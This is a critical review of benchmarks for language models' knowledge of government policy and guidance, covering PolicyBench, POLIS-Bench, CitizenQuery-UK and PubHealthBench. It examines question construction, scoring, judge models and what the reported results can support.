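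The Chinese documents all came from the State Council's online repository. The United States has no central repository of federal policies, so the team used the websites of 12 departments, including Treasury, Energy and Veterans Affairs. They collected most of the documents by hand because the sites were hard to navigate automatically and many policies had attachments. They also gathered commentary, interviews and news about the policies. The American sources for these were CNN, Fox News and Reuters.

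The team then filtered the collection in three steps:

1. They looked for documents with nearly identical titles, compared their contents and kept the most complete version.
2. They removed texts without policy content, such as meeting announcements, staff appointments, holiday schedules and bare tables of contents. A list of title keywords, including "Weekly Agenda", helped to find them.
3. They removed documents from before 2000 and those that the same authority had explicitly replaced.

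This left 721 Chinese and 603 US policies, along with 1,890 Chinese and 1,082 US supplementary items. The third filter removes a policy only if a later document explicitly replaces it, so a press release about a closed grant round would stay in.

Bao and colleagues use "policy" loosely. They list 20 of the US documents, and about half have the titles of press releases, such as an announcement of subsidies for the chip company GlobalWafers. The list also includes three letters from the Secretary of Education, an Arctic strategy and a Veterans Affairs directive on the standard setup of desktop computers. The Chinese list includes binding measures on moving hazardous waste, but also a speech on the 70th anniversary of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. A model can know these texts well without knowing much about what the law requires.

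From this material the team made 20,935 questions of ten types:

| Level | Type of question | Chinese | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Articles and dates | 4,498 | 3,351 | 7,849 |
| | Terminology | 237 | 126 | 363 |
| | Organizations | 268 | 228 | 496 |
| Understanding | Ideas | 1,219 | 1,013 | 2,232 |
| | Interests | 1,145 | 996 | 2,141 |
| | Institutions | 1,620 | 1,484 | 3,104 |
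| Application | Numerical reasoning | 918 | 452 | 1,370 |
| | Scenario decisions | 77 | 179 | 256 |
| | Procedures and implementation | 320 | 391 | 711 |
| | Policy logic and values | 1,199 | 1,214 | 2,413 |

A single type, covering articles, dates and other specific figures, makes up 90% of the memorization questions, so a model that is bad at remembering dates will look bad at recall in general. Knowing when an agreement took effect is also a rather different skill from knowing what it obliges the parties to do.

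### Ideas, interests and institutions

The middle level follows the "3I" framework from policy studies, which explains a policy by its ideas (the beliefs and values behind it), interests (the groups that gain or lose from it) and institutions (the rules and organisations that shape how it works). For the beehive rule in the first section, a question about ideas might be why the county wants a register (perhaps to trace bee diseases). A question about interests might be who benefits from the exemption for schools, and one about institutions might be how registration works.

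This overlaps with interpretation as lawyers understand it, since a provision's meaning depends partly on its purpose and the people it affects. But the framework has no category for what lawyers most often disagree about, which is what a particular word covers. For example, whether "teaching" includes an open day for parents is not a question about ideas, interests or institutions. PolicyBench's nearest category is terminology, which belongs to memorization and tests recall of terms as the document states them.

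### How a recall question gets its wrong options

A language model drafts the recall questions. Its prompt contains the title and text of a policy and asks for five to ten fill-in-the-blank questions and three to eight true-or-false questions, depending on the length of the text. Each question has to begin with the policy's full name, and the answer should preferably be a single word or phrase. The prompt rules out trivia such as file numbers and asks for variety, so that the questions are not all about dates. (The table suggests that this last instruction had a limited effect.)

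One of the published examples is about a nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the Philippines. The sentence says when the agreement entered into force, with the date masked. The answer is July 2. To turn this into a multiple-choice question, the team needs three distractors, and it gets them in a rather clever way:

1. Software picks a model at random from a pool and gives it the question, with "July 2" listed as a wrong answer.
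2. The prompt tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, to keep the answer short and to avoid repeating the mistake. Suppose it answers "July 1".
3. The software keeps this answer if it is new and differs from the true one.
4. It picks a model again and shows it both dates as wrong answers. The process repeats until there are three distractors.
5. The software shuffles the four options.

The distractors are therefore the models' best guesses when the correct answer is excluded. They will usually be the same type as the correct answer, a date for a date or an agency for an agency, and will sound plausible to a language model. This should make them harder to eliminate than distractors that one person wrote in a hurry. Using several models also keeps any one model's tendencies from shaping all the options.

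One weakness of the method is that the models supplying the distractors aren't shown the policy, so only by luck do they produce the ones an examiner would choose. For the nuclear agreement, a good distractor would be the date the two countries signed it. For a rule with an exception, it would be the answer someone would reach by forgetting the exception.

Telling a model that a true answer is wrong may also lead it to give another true answer. In a second example, the question is which body SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance abuse services, belongs to, and the correct answer is the Department of Health and Human Services. A model told that this is wrong could reasonably reply "the federal government", which is also correct. The prompt requires an answer that differs in meaning and in fact, and "the federal government" arguably meets that requirement. The published procedure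 has no automatic check that a distractor is false, so the human reviewers have to catch such cases.

Finally, the distractors may mislead some models more than others. A model that shares the pool's misconceptions will tend to choose them, while one that can tell an official document's style from a chatbot's may pick the correct answer by its style alone. Bao and colleagues tested for such biases.

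### Who wrote and checked the questions

Five senior doctoral candidates in public policy, law and computational social science led the work, and three undergraduates helped with formatting and cleaning. Language models drafted the memorization questions. For the understanding questions, models analysed each policy in terms of ideas, interests and institutions, and the questions came from these analyses. Bao and colleagues state that only the doctoral researchers did the substantive writing at this level. This is hard to reconcile with the use of models unless the researchers rewrote the drafts. People wrote the application questions by hand, from realistic situations found in commentary and news.

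Who wrote a question therefore depends on its level. If a model does better on application than on recall, this could be because doctoral students and language models write different sorts of questions.

The team checked a sample of 3,000 questions for clarity, relevance and faithfulness to the source. Average ratings were above 95% on every criterion at every level. Two people independently checked 600 of these questions, and Bao and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement with the same formula that corrects a test score for guessing.

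Kappa was 0.856 for the annotators' agreement on which of the three levels a question belongs to. If the 600 questions had the same mix of levels as the full sample (half memorization, a third understanding, a sixth application), random assignment in those proportions would produce 39% agreement. The kappa would then mean that the annotators agreed on about 91% of the questions.

The team converted the three five-point quality ratings to "accept" or "reject" before measuring agreement between annotators. Kappa ranged from 0.827 for faithfulness to 0.877 for relevance. These figures probably depend on only a few questions, because the quality ratings were so high that few questions would be rejected.

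Four outside experts then reviewed 120 questions. Two were doctoral candidates in public policy, one was a professor of computational social science and one was a senior sociologist. They judged 96.1% of the answers in the key to be correct and 94.5% of the questions to be appropriate. If the first figure holds for the whole benchmark, roughly 800 questions have a wrong answer in the key. The experts' agreement on the levels was 0.86 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people.

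This shows that people who use PolicyBench's definitions sort the questions in much the same way, but not that the definitions correspond to three different skills. If the definition of application includes questions about a policy's motives, careful annotators will agree to label them as application.

### The labels against PolicyBench's own examples

Bao and colleagues give one example for each of the ten types. The three memorization examples all ask for stated facts, as they should. The other seven are less clear:

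| Label | Question, in short | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | With whom does the Big Data Project mainly work to open up access to environmental data? | Cloud service providers |
| Interest | Can Tribal entities apply for the US Department of Agriculture's 2501 Program grants? | True |
| Institution | Which category of a clean energy program is for projects that pass 50% of their benefits to low-income households? | Category 4 |
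| Numerical reasoning | What does the local government pay for a FEMA project whose cost rises by 1.91%? | $7,640 |
| Scenario decision | What would a new safety rule have required of the Colonial Pipeline during a leak? | Stage response personnel in predefined zones |
| Procedures | What is a necessary condition for transferring nuclear reactors under a US agreement with Thailand? | Commitment to nonproliferation standards |
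| Policy logic and values | Which part of Washington DC's housing strategy conflicts with Scott Turner's goal of less reliance on government aid? | Funding for emergency rental assistance |

The first three examples come from the understanding level, but all of them test recall. The Big Data Project question states the project's purpose, which is to make environmental data available to everyone, and asks only for the name of the partners. The grant question asks whom a program covers. The announcement presumably lists who is eligible, so a model that remembers the list doesn't have to interpret anything, as it might for other questions about coverage. The clean energy question asks for a category number. A model could answer all three correctly without being able to explain the purpose of any of these policies.

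The numerical example has a different problem. FEMA is the US agency for disaster relief. The question describes a $2 million project with an 80% federal share and a cost increase of 1.91%, and asks how much the local government pays. The calculation behind the key is:

- cost increase: 1.91% of $2,000,000 = $38,200
- local share of the increase: 20% of $38,200 = **$7,640**

But the question as written asks about the whole cost of the project, which is now $2,038,200. The local government's 20% share of that is $407,640, and a model that takes the question literally will give this figure. In the multiple-choice format, it might infer the intended meaning because $407,640 is not among the options. In the open-ended format, which PolicyBench uses for some application questions, it would probably score zero, because the model judge is instructed to give no points for a calculation with the wrong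 final answer, whatever the explanation.

Even with a corrected answer key, the FEMA question would hardly test knowledge of policy, because it supplies every number needed for the calculation. Bao and colleagues mention a better example in their discussion of errors. A Chinese policy requires local governments to spend a share of their revenue from land sales on rural areas, and a model failed to work out the amount. That calculation requires knowing which revenue the percentage applies to, so a model could do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer.

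The Colonial Pipeline question tests knowledge of what the rule requires, even though it names a company and an event. The rule would require the same of any pipeline operator with a leak, whereas the answer to a real application question should change when the facts change. One of the error cases comes closer to this. In it, the model recommends immediately dismissing a volunteer who broke the rules, although the policy requires disciplinary steps first. If the volunteer had already been through those steps, dismissal might have been right.

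The procedures example asks for a condition in an agreement and has no scenario. Most people would guess "commitment to nonproliferation standards" for a nuclear treaty. The example fits the definition of its type, which expressly includes memory of specific procedures. The definition of policy logic and values covers the motives and aims of a policy. That is very close to the definition of idea questions, which cover the values behind a policy, yet the two types belong to different levels. The question about Scott Turner, the US housing secretary, asks which of a city's programs clashes with a politician's aims. It takes some political understanding, but it doesn't ask what a rule requires.

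Questions on policy logic and values make up 2,413 of PolicyBench's 4,750 application questions, or 51%. Scenario decisions, the type closest to asking what a rule requires in a given situation, make up 256, or 5%, and only 77 of those are Chinese. A model could get every scenario decision wrong and still answer 95% of the application questions correctly.

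## What PolicyBench found, and whether its levels can be compared

Bao and colleagues gave PolicyBench to eleven models, which did best on the application questions. On the Chinese questions, recall scores ran from 41.8% to 62.0% and application scores from 68.5% to 80.3%, so the lowest application score was above the highest recall score. But the models almost certainly answered without seeing the policies, and a model can't apply a rule it doesn't know, so the application questions must be answerable without the kind of detail that the recall questions ask for. The higher application scores therefore aren't good evidence that models apply policies better than they remember them. The levels also differ in format, scoring and who wrote the questions.

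### Scores by level and country

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so they were at least a year old when the paper appeared in July 2026. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score, 66.34%. The other models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

On the US questions, both Claude models scored almost the same on understanding and application. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Bao and colleagues used for a separate experiment, scored 19 points higher on application than on understanding for the Chinese questions (64.7% against 45.7%), but only 4 points higher for the US ones (46.7% against 42.3%). The mix of questions explains little of this difference between countries. Numerical reasoning, one of the two question types on which models did best, makes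 up 37% of the Chinese application questions and 20% of the US ones. Even if numerical questions were 15 points easier than the rest, that would account for only about 2.5 points of the difference.

Averaged over the models and levels, scores were slightly higher on the US questions (62.39%) than on the Chinese ones (61.02%). Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because models train mostly on English and because Chinese policy texts are denser. But the two sets come from different documents, so a gap of 1.4 points could just mean that the US questions were slightly easier. QwQ-32B scored higher in Chinese (65.33%) than in English (58.00%).

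Bao and colleagues attribute the weaker recall to how language models are trained. A model picks up dates and exact terms in pre-training, when it learns from an enormous body of text, but it can't always retrieve them precisely. Understanding and application depend more on reasoning, which developers work on in post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. On this view, the high application scores reflect general reasoning skill more than mastery of policy.

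DeepSeek's two models allow a partial check of this explanation, because they share the same pre-training but R1 then had far more training in reasoning. R1's overall score was 7 points higher than V3's, which fits the explanation. The understanding scores fit it less well. If understanding and application questions draw on the same reasoning skills, models should do well on both, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 56% and 58.5% on understanding, below their own overall averages. Bao and colleagues conclude that models perform well on recall and application but struggle with understanding, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese recall scores of 41.8% to 62.0%.

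PolicyBench also examines individual errors. In one recall question about US states that had adopted a healthcare policy, a model chose New Mexico when the answer was California. Models also confused the Chinese terms *jiandu* and *jianguan*, which both refer to official supervision but are not interchangeable in regulations. In an understanding question about a policy on financial leasing, a model picked "supply-side structural reform", a familiar slogan, as the main idea, although the policy refers explicitly to the Belt and Road Initiative. In a free-text application question, models made up plausible principles of cooperation instead of giving the ones listed in the document. All of these errors, including the one from the application level, look like failures to know or find what a particular document states. They are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error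 was.

### Whether the models saw the policies

Bao and colleagues formally define their task as answering a question given a policy text, which would make PolicyBench an open-book test. They added this definition after reviewers objected that the paper had none, and it doesn't seem to describe the tests they ran. They attribute the weak recall scores to models recalling facts unreliably from pre-training and suggest retrieval as a possible remedy, but neither point would be relevant if the facts were already in the prompt. The recall scores are also far too low for an open-book test, since even a modest 2025 model could find the date the nuclear agreement took effect if it were given the text.

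A few remarks suggest the opposite. Bao and colleagues write that the model which miscalculated a rural funding quota had "all necessary information". This could mean that the policy was in the prompt, or that the question included the relevant figures, as the FEMA question does.

If the test was closed-book, the score on scenarios is about *r* × *a*, as in the first section, so it can't be higher than *r*, the chance of recalling the rule. A model that recalls 62% of the relevant rules will get at most 62% of the scenarios right, apart from lucky guesses. Application scores of up to 80.3% therefore mean that the two levels draw on different knowledge. For example, a model can know that a grant program requires a 20% local contribution without knowing the date of the announcement. It can also answer some application questions without knowing the policy, by doing arithmetic with figures from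 the question or choosing the most sensible option.

Guessing can't explain why application scores are higher than recall scores. Bao and colleagues test recall and understanding with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and add free-text questions for application. Under the assumption least favourable to application, all the recall questions had four options and all the application questions were true or false. Correcting for guessing would then give Chinese scores of 22% to 49% for recall and 37% to 61% for application. Free-text questions are hard to guess, so including them would increase application's lead.

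### Partial credit and self-grading

A model that answers July 1 to a recall question gets nothing if the answer key has July 2, but a free-text application answer can earn part of the marks. The judge scores it from 0 to 5 against a list of key points and may also reward correct points that are not on the list. An answer that is "mostly correct, with minor issues" gets a 4, or 80%.

Each free-text question also counts five times as much as a multiple-choice or true-or-false question. If one in five application questions were free-text, the free-text questions would account for five of every nine points in the application score. That score therefore depends heavily on how generously the judges grade.

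Bao and colleagues published the marks for ten free-text answers, which they used to check whether the judges were consistent. The average was 3.66 out of 5, or 73%. Only one of the ten answers got full marks in all three rounds of grading, so strict scoring would have given 10%. Ten answers are too few to estimate a pass rate, but they show how much the choice of scoring matters when one level has partial credit and the others don't.

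The judges were fairly consistent. Two models from a pool of four marked each answer, and a third also marked it if their marks differed by more than a point. Over the three rounds, the standard deviation for any one answer was at most 0.29 points. The judges' marks had a correlation of 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in public policy, and 94% were within one point of the human mark. But one point is 20% of the scale, and the judges could have given consistently higher marks than the humans despite the high correlation. The average error of 0.42 points, or 8% of the scale, would matter if the errors were mostly in one direction.

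The four judges, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were also among the eleven models tested. Unless the software prevented it, each would have helped to mark half of its own answers. Any advantage was probably small, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 64.1% across the two countries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a judge, averaged 63.8%. A larger worry for comparing levels is that the judges might favour the style of language models in general, which would raise every model's application score but not its recall score.

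### How much the question writer matters

Bao and colleagues also tested whether scores depend on which model wrote the questions and distractors. GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Qwen-3 each produced a set, and seven models answered each set separately as well as a mixture of all three:

| Model | Mixed set (%) | Claude-4-Sonnet's questions (%) | GPT-4o's questions (%) | Qwen-3's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
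| Qwen-3 | 89 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 84 | 69 | 49 | 89 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 83 | 81 | 85 | 90 |
| Llama-4 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 71 | 82 | 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 59 | 74 | 85 |
| Claude-4-Haiku | 60 | 47 | 81 | 86 |

PolicyBench concludes that models favour or penalise questions they wrote themselves. GPT-4o did 7 points better on its own questions than on the mixed set, and Claude-4-Sonnet did 15 points worse on its own. A simpler explanation for most of this is that the question sets were not equally hard. In the table, every model did best on Qwen-3's questions, and every model except Claude-4-Sonnet did worst on Claude-4-Sonnet's. GPT-4o's gain was not unusual either, since Llama-4, Claude-4-Haiku and the two Qwen models also did 7 points better on average on GPT-4o's questions than on the mixed set.

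Claude-4-Sonnet scored 49% on GPT-4o's questions, which is odd because a smaller Claude model scored 81%. Bao and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.34 between how models rank on GPT-4o's questions and how they rank on the mixed set, and they take this as proof that a benchmark from a single model is biased. Without Claude-4-Sonnet, the correlation is 0.84.

Something may have gone wrong with that model's runs. It also scored 52% when GPT-4o's questions were left out, although it scored 69% and 89% on the two remaining sets separately. The combined score should have been between those two. Perhaps the software failed to read some of its answers, or the sets contained different questions.

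The experiment still matters for comparing the levels. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% or 85% depending on which model wrote the questions, a difference of 26 points, while the best recall and application scores on the Chinese set differ by 18 points. Language models drafted the recall questions and people wrote the application questions, so the difference in authorship alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the levels. Mixing questions from several models makes the recall score depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't make recall questions as hard as application questions.

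The scores in this experiment are also much higher than in the main results. GPT-4o got 75% on the mixed set, which Bao and colleagues describe as the standard PolicyBench setting, but 59% in the main table. Five of the seven models scored at least 75%, while the best score in the main table was 66%. The experiment presumably used a smaller and easier selection of questions. The averages also contain mistakes. The table gives Claude-4-Haiku an average of 91.2% across all conditions, but its best score in any condition was 86%.

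### Students and experts

Human scores could help show whether one level is simply harder. Bao and colleagues recruited 12 university students from China and the United States, none with policy expertise, and gave each of them 100 random questions. They answered some questions from memory and others with the policy text available. The text helped them a lot with recall but hardly at all with understanding.

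The small difference on understanding is surprising, because the published examples from that level ask for facts that a reader could look up. These examples may be unusual, with most understanding questions requiring interpretation. The students may also have guessed many of the answers without the text, as one might guess that a project to put data online works with cloud companies. Or they may not have had the patience to search long documents. The result is some evidence that the understanding level is more than a second recall test, though it doesn't show what the level measures.

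The students did best on recall and worst on understanding. The four experts who reviewed the answer key instead did worst on recall, scoring 82.3%, compared with 88.4% on understanding and 90.1% on application. They had the policies available, which should have made recall the easiest level. The few errors they had found in the answer key can explain only a small part of the 18% of recall questions they got wrong. More likely, they sometimes missed a detail or relied on memory. The difference of 8 points between recall and application could also be mostly chance, because the experts' 120 questions come to about 40 per level if evenly divided.

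Bao and colleagues describe the best models as comparable to the experts on recall and significantly behind on the other two levels. The Chinese scores suggest the opposite for recall and application, since the best model trailed the experts' average by 20 points on recall and 10 points on application. The experts had the policies and the models apparently didn't, so the experts' lead combines better reasoning with access to the text. Only an open-book test of the models could separate the two.

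### Correlations based on four models

To show that PolicyBench measures something new, Bao and colleagues compared four models' scores on it with their scores on LegalBench and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Model | PolicyBench, overall (%) | PolicyBench, understanding (%) | LegalBench (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.1 | 58.5 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
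| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 64.1 | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 56.1 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 80.1 | 81.9 |

The overall PolicyBench score correlates at −0.69 with MMLU-Pro and −0.07 with LegalBench. Bao and colleagues infer from the first figure that policy analysis involves a kind of logic that general tests miss, and from the second that understanding a policy's ideas and interests is fundamentally different from applying law.

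Four models are too few to support either claim. Even if two benchmarks were unrelated, four models would produce a correlation of 0.69 or stronger, positive or negative, about 31% of the time. The four models also score within 4 points of one another on both of the other benchmarks, so small changes in any score could reverse the result. The claim about LegalBench concerns understanding, which has its own column in the table. That column's correlation with LegalBench is +0.66, which is no more reliable than the other figures but points in the opposite direction.

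### Training a model on PolicyBench

Bao and colleagues also used PolicyBench to train a model, PolicyMoE. They started with Qwen2.5-7B and trained three small add-ons, called experts, on the questions from the three levels. A separate component, the router, sends each new question to one expert. They used 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing.

| Level | Chinese, before and after (%) | US, before and after (%) |
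|---|---|---|
| Recall | 36.9 → 41.8 | 23.4 → 35.4 |
| Understanding | 45.7 → 47.0 | 42.3 → 42.8 |
| Application | 64.7 → 69.1 | 46.7 → 57.5 |

Recall and application improved, but understanding hardly changed. The paper reports these changes as relative gains, so the 12-point increase in US recall appears as 51.73%. On the Chinese questions, the trained model scored about the same as the weakest of the eleven larger models in both recall and application. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one add-on for all three levels, produced about half as much improvement in recall and application and also had almost no effect on understanding.

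The original model scored 23.4% on US recall, below the 25% expected from random guessing even if every question had four options. Either it often failed to answer in the required format, or the wrong options were plausible enough to mislead it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format and the style of correct answers.

Some of PolicyMoE's gain in recall may also come from overlap between the training and test questions. A single policy could yield up to 18 recall questions. If Bao and colleagues divided the questions at random, PolicyMoE trained on many of the documents it was later tested on, and a true-or-false question in the training set could contain a date needed to answer a question in the test set. The higher recall score would then partly reflect contamination rather than a better general ability to recall policies.

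### POLIS-Bench: the same tasks with the text supplied

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, November 2025) puts the policy in the prompt and finds that applying it is slightly harder for models than reading it. The benchmark uses Chinese and English policy texts from official websites, all from about the previous five years, with the longer ones split into shorter pieces. For each text, a language model wrote questions for three tasks (finding and explaining a clause, proposing a solution to a problem, and judging compliance) and marked the passage that contained the answer.

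All the answers are free text, and one judge, QwQ-32B, marks them as correct or incorrect. An answer passes only if its main idea agrees with the reference and the reference supports its details. The judge also checks for invented content and for information that the reference doesn't cover. Because the three tasks share a format, a source of questions and a judge, they are easier to compare than PolicyBench's levels are.

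| Task | Chinese, average of 11 models (%) | English, average of 11 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining clauses | 58 | 65 |
| Proposing solutions | 57 | 65 |
| Judging compliance | 56 | 60 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that judging compliance is significantly more difficult because models must combine more context and reason about the limits of a clause. The average scores differ by only 2 points in Chinese and 5 in English. Their main example is a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 74% on clauses and 56% on compliance in English. DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, did slightly better on compliance than on clauses in both languages. The test set has 558 questions, or about 93 for each task in each language, so a model's score on one task could easily be off by 5 points.

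The compliance task also seems to involve less application than its name suggests. In one published case, the policy mentions "compliance requirements" without explaining them, and the model had to recognise that this information was missing. Two small models made up data privacy requirements. The case is a useful test of whether a model stays within the text, but it doesn't require the model to compare anyone's conduct with a rule.

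A high score also doesn't necessarily require much legal skill. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,500 of their questions. Its accuracy on the three tasks rose from 51–55% to 95–96%, well above that of every larger model. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, stayed at 37%. A small amount of training is unlikely to have made it a better judge of compliance than DeepSeek-R1. It probably learned to imitate the reference answers, which quote or closely paraphrase the relevant passage and add nothing.

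However, similar wording alone was not enough to pass, because an answer can repeat most of a clause and still get the point wrong. Yang and colleagues also measured how close each answer was in meaning to the reference by comparing sentences numerically. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity of the 11 models, 0.71, but the lowest accuracy, 40%. DeepSeek-R1 had a similarity of 0.65 and an accuracy of 77%.

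The judge can also miss such errors if the reference overlooks a legal distinction. One question about solutions is what technology companies are *required* to do to promote public understanding of science. Under Article 23 of the policy, they "shall" carry out activities for the public and "are encouraged" to open their laboratories and production lines. Yang and colleagues praise a fine-tuned model for giving "the two core actions specified in the text", although only the first is required.

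## Government guidance: what models know of agency pages

People usually find out what a benefit rule or vaccination schedule means for them from an agency's web page, not the statute, and many now ask a chatbot. CitizenQuery-UK and PubHealthBench test models' knowledge of such pages in the United Kingdom, and CIVI does so for Canada, the United States and Australia. PolicyBench has questions on US agency announcements, but these benchmarks mostly use guidance that tells readers what to do. Models are much better at picking a correct statement of guidance from a list than at writing one, and they answer nearly every question when given the right page. Few of the questions require a model to apply a rule to a person's circumstances.

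### CitizenQuery-UK: questions and answers from gov.uk

For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected the text of 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. They then had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, write roughly nine question-and-answer pairs per page. They prompted it to invent a persona (age, job, income, region and so on), ask a realistic question as that person, and answer it using only the page. Examples in the style of online forums kept the wording informal. After removing faulty output, the team had 22,066 pairs on 16 subjects, from benefits to driving.

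Qwen's answers are the answer key. The team decided against checking models' answers directly against gov.uk, because one page may contain different rules for under-18s and for people who aren't British citizens, and a judge would have to work out which of them apply to the person asking. Majithia and colleagues assume that Qwen got this right when it wrote the key. Qwen therefore did the part of the job closest to legal application, and people checked only 100 of its answers. One published answer states that a payment from the tax authority typically takes three weeks but can take "up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details, which is confusing at best. (The persona asking, an employer who owes a member of staff a tax refund, is a girl under 18.)

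The models answer closed-book, and software scores them in four steps:

1. A small classifier checks whether the model declined to answer. If it did, the answer gets no accuracy score.
2. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the answer into separate claims. It has already split the reference answer into facts in the same way.
3. The same Llama model marks each claim as supported or unsupported by those facts.
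4. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that are supported) and recall (the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, capped at 1).

If the reference contains five facts and a model makes eight claims, six of them supported, precision is 0.75 and recall is 1. The score is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

### Long answers and few refusals

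The team tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and OpenAI's four ChatGPT models on 500. These are some of the results, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Claims beyond the reference | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3 | 92.3 | +16.6 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 | 92.3 | +6.7 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 92.3 | +8.4 | 0.71 |
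| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 89.7 | +5.4 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 81.0 | 95.6 | +14.2 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | +5.7 | 1.37 |

The models almost never declined to answer. The classifier wrongly flags about 0.67% of answers as refusals, and only Kimi K2's refusal rate is clearly above that. The median scores are well above the means because most answers score highly and a minority score very badly. The Open Data Institute, the London organisation behind the benchmark, published some of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also found chatbots presenting the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied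 everywhere.

The high scores can overstate how complete the models' answers are. Majithia and colleagues chose their formula partly to stop models from raising their scores through repetition or length, but it counts supported claims rather than the facts they cover. A model that makes five supported claims about one fact gets full recall on a five-fact reference, even if it leaves out the exception that matters to the person asking.

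Claude 4.5 Haiku's result also suggests that the judge was lenient. With perfect recall, a score of 87.3 needs a precision of about 77%. If every supported claim matched a different fact, an answer with 16.6 surplus claims would need a reference with about 57 facts to reach that precision. The average reference answer is only 499 characters long, which would mean one fact every nine characters. This calculation treats averages as if they came from a single question, but that can't explain such a large mismatch. The judge must have counted several claims as supported by the same fact or accepted claims that the reference doesn't contain.

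In a second run, the prompt included three example answers. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored slightly lower. The Open Data Institute concludes that models asked to be concise don't prioritise gov.uk over other sources. But with this formula, shorter answers have fewer chances to reach full recall, so scores could fall even if the models drew on the same knowledge.

### PubHealthBench: the same questions with and without options

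Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, work at the UK Health Security Agency and tested 24 models on the agency's own guidance. They built the benchmark, PubHealthBench, with a largely automatic pipeline:

1. Software extracted the text of 1,150 guidance documents and split it at the headings into 20,488 passages.
2. A language model picked out the passages that contain a public health recommendation. After the team removed very long ones, 7,946 were left.
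3. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two questions per passage, each with one correct answer and six distractors. It also saw the neighbouring passages, which gave it material for plausible distractors.
4. An older Llama model filtered out questions with apparent errors. The team then dropped withdrawn guidance and evened out the numbers of questions from web pages and PDFs.

This left 8,090 questions from 687 documents. Experts reviewed 800 of them and judged about 5.5% to be invalid, mostly because a distractor was as good as the official answer.

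The best models did very well on these questions from memory. GPT-4.5 scored 92.5%, compared with 88% for five people who weren't public health specialists but could use a search engine, at a suggested two minutes per question. Then Harris and colleagues took 760 of the reviewed questions, removed the options and asked the models to answer in their own words:

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Free-form (%) |
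|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 70 |
| o3-mini | 88 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 92 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 40 |
| Phi-4 4B | 81 | 18 |

Every model did worse, by 17 to 63 points. Guessing explains very little of this, since the chance level with seven options is only 14%. Correcting for it lowers Phi-4 4B's multiple-choice score from 81% to 78%. Refusals can even make the drop look smaller than it is. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 60%, but it had refused about one multiple-choice question in eight and got 92% of the rest right.

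A question about scabies in care homes shows why the format matters. It asks how long staff should keep up heightened surveillance after an outbreak. To choose "12 weeks" from a list, a model only has to rate it as more likely than the six alternatives on offer. To write "12 weeks", it has to rate it above every other period it could name. In the free-form test, o1 wrote four weeks. It also advised a gap of at least 12 months between two meningitis vaccines that the guidance allows at any interval, and it recommended stopping a flu drug when the guidance is to continue it and arrange urgent resistance testing. (The scabies question has a flaw of its own. It asks about the time after treatment ends, but the guidance counts the 12 weeks from the start of symptoms in the last case.)

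These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher in both formats. But the gap between the formats affects how to interpret other benchmarks. People who ask a chatbot about scabies don't supply seven options, so a multiple-choice score overstates how often they will get the right answer. PolicyBench's recall scores must overstate this too, since its recall questions also come with options.

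Part of the drop is due to stricter marking. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the official answer, the source passage and five related passages. It fails any answer that omits a key detail or adds one that isn't in those passages, even if the addition is true. Neither mistake is possible when a model only picks a multiple-choice option. In an analysis of the failed answers, though, the main problems were omissions and contradictions of the guidance, not additions. In a trial, the judge correctly identified over 99% of right and wrong answers, but these were multiple-choice options inserted into chatbot-style sentences, which are much easier to mark than long, partly correct answers.

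The effect of how answers are marked is clearest for Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 84.2 on CitizenQuery-UK, where it graded its own answers and could earn partial credit, but only 18% on PubHealthBench's free-form test. The guidance differs too, since much of PubHealthBench covers guidance for clinicians and other professionals, but the model scored 38% even on guidance for the general public.

### CIVI: models that can search

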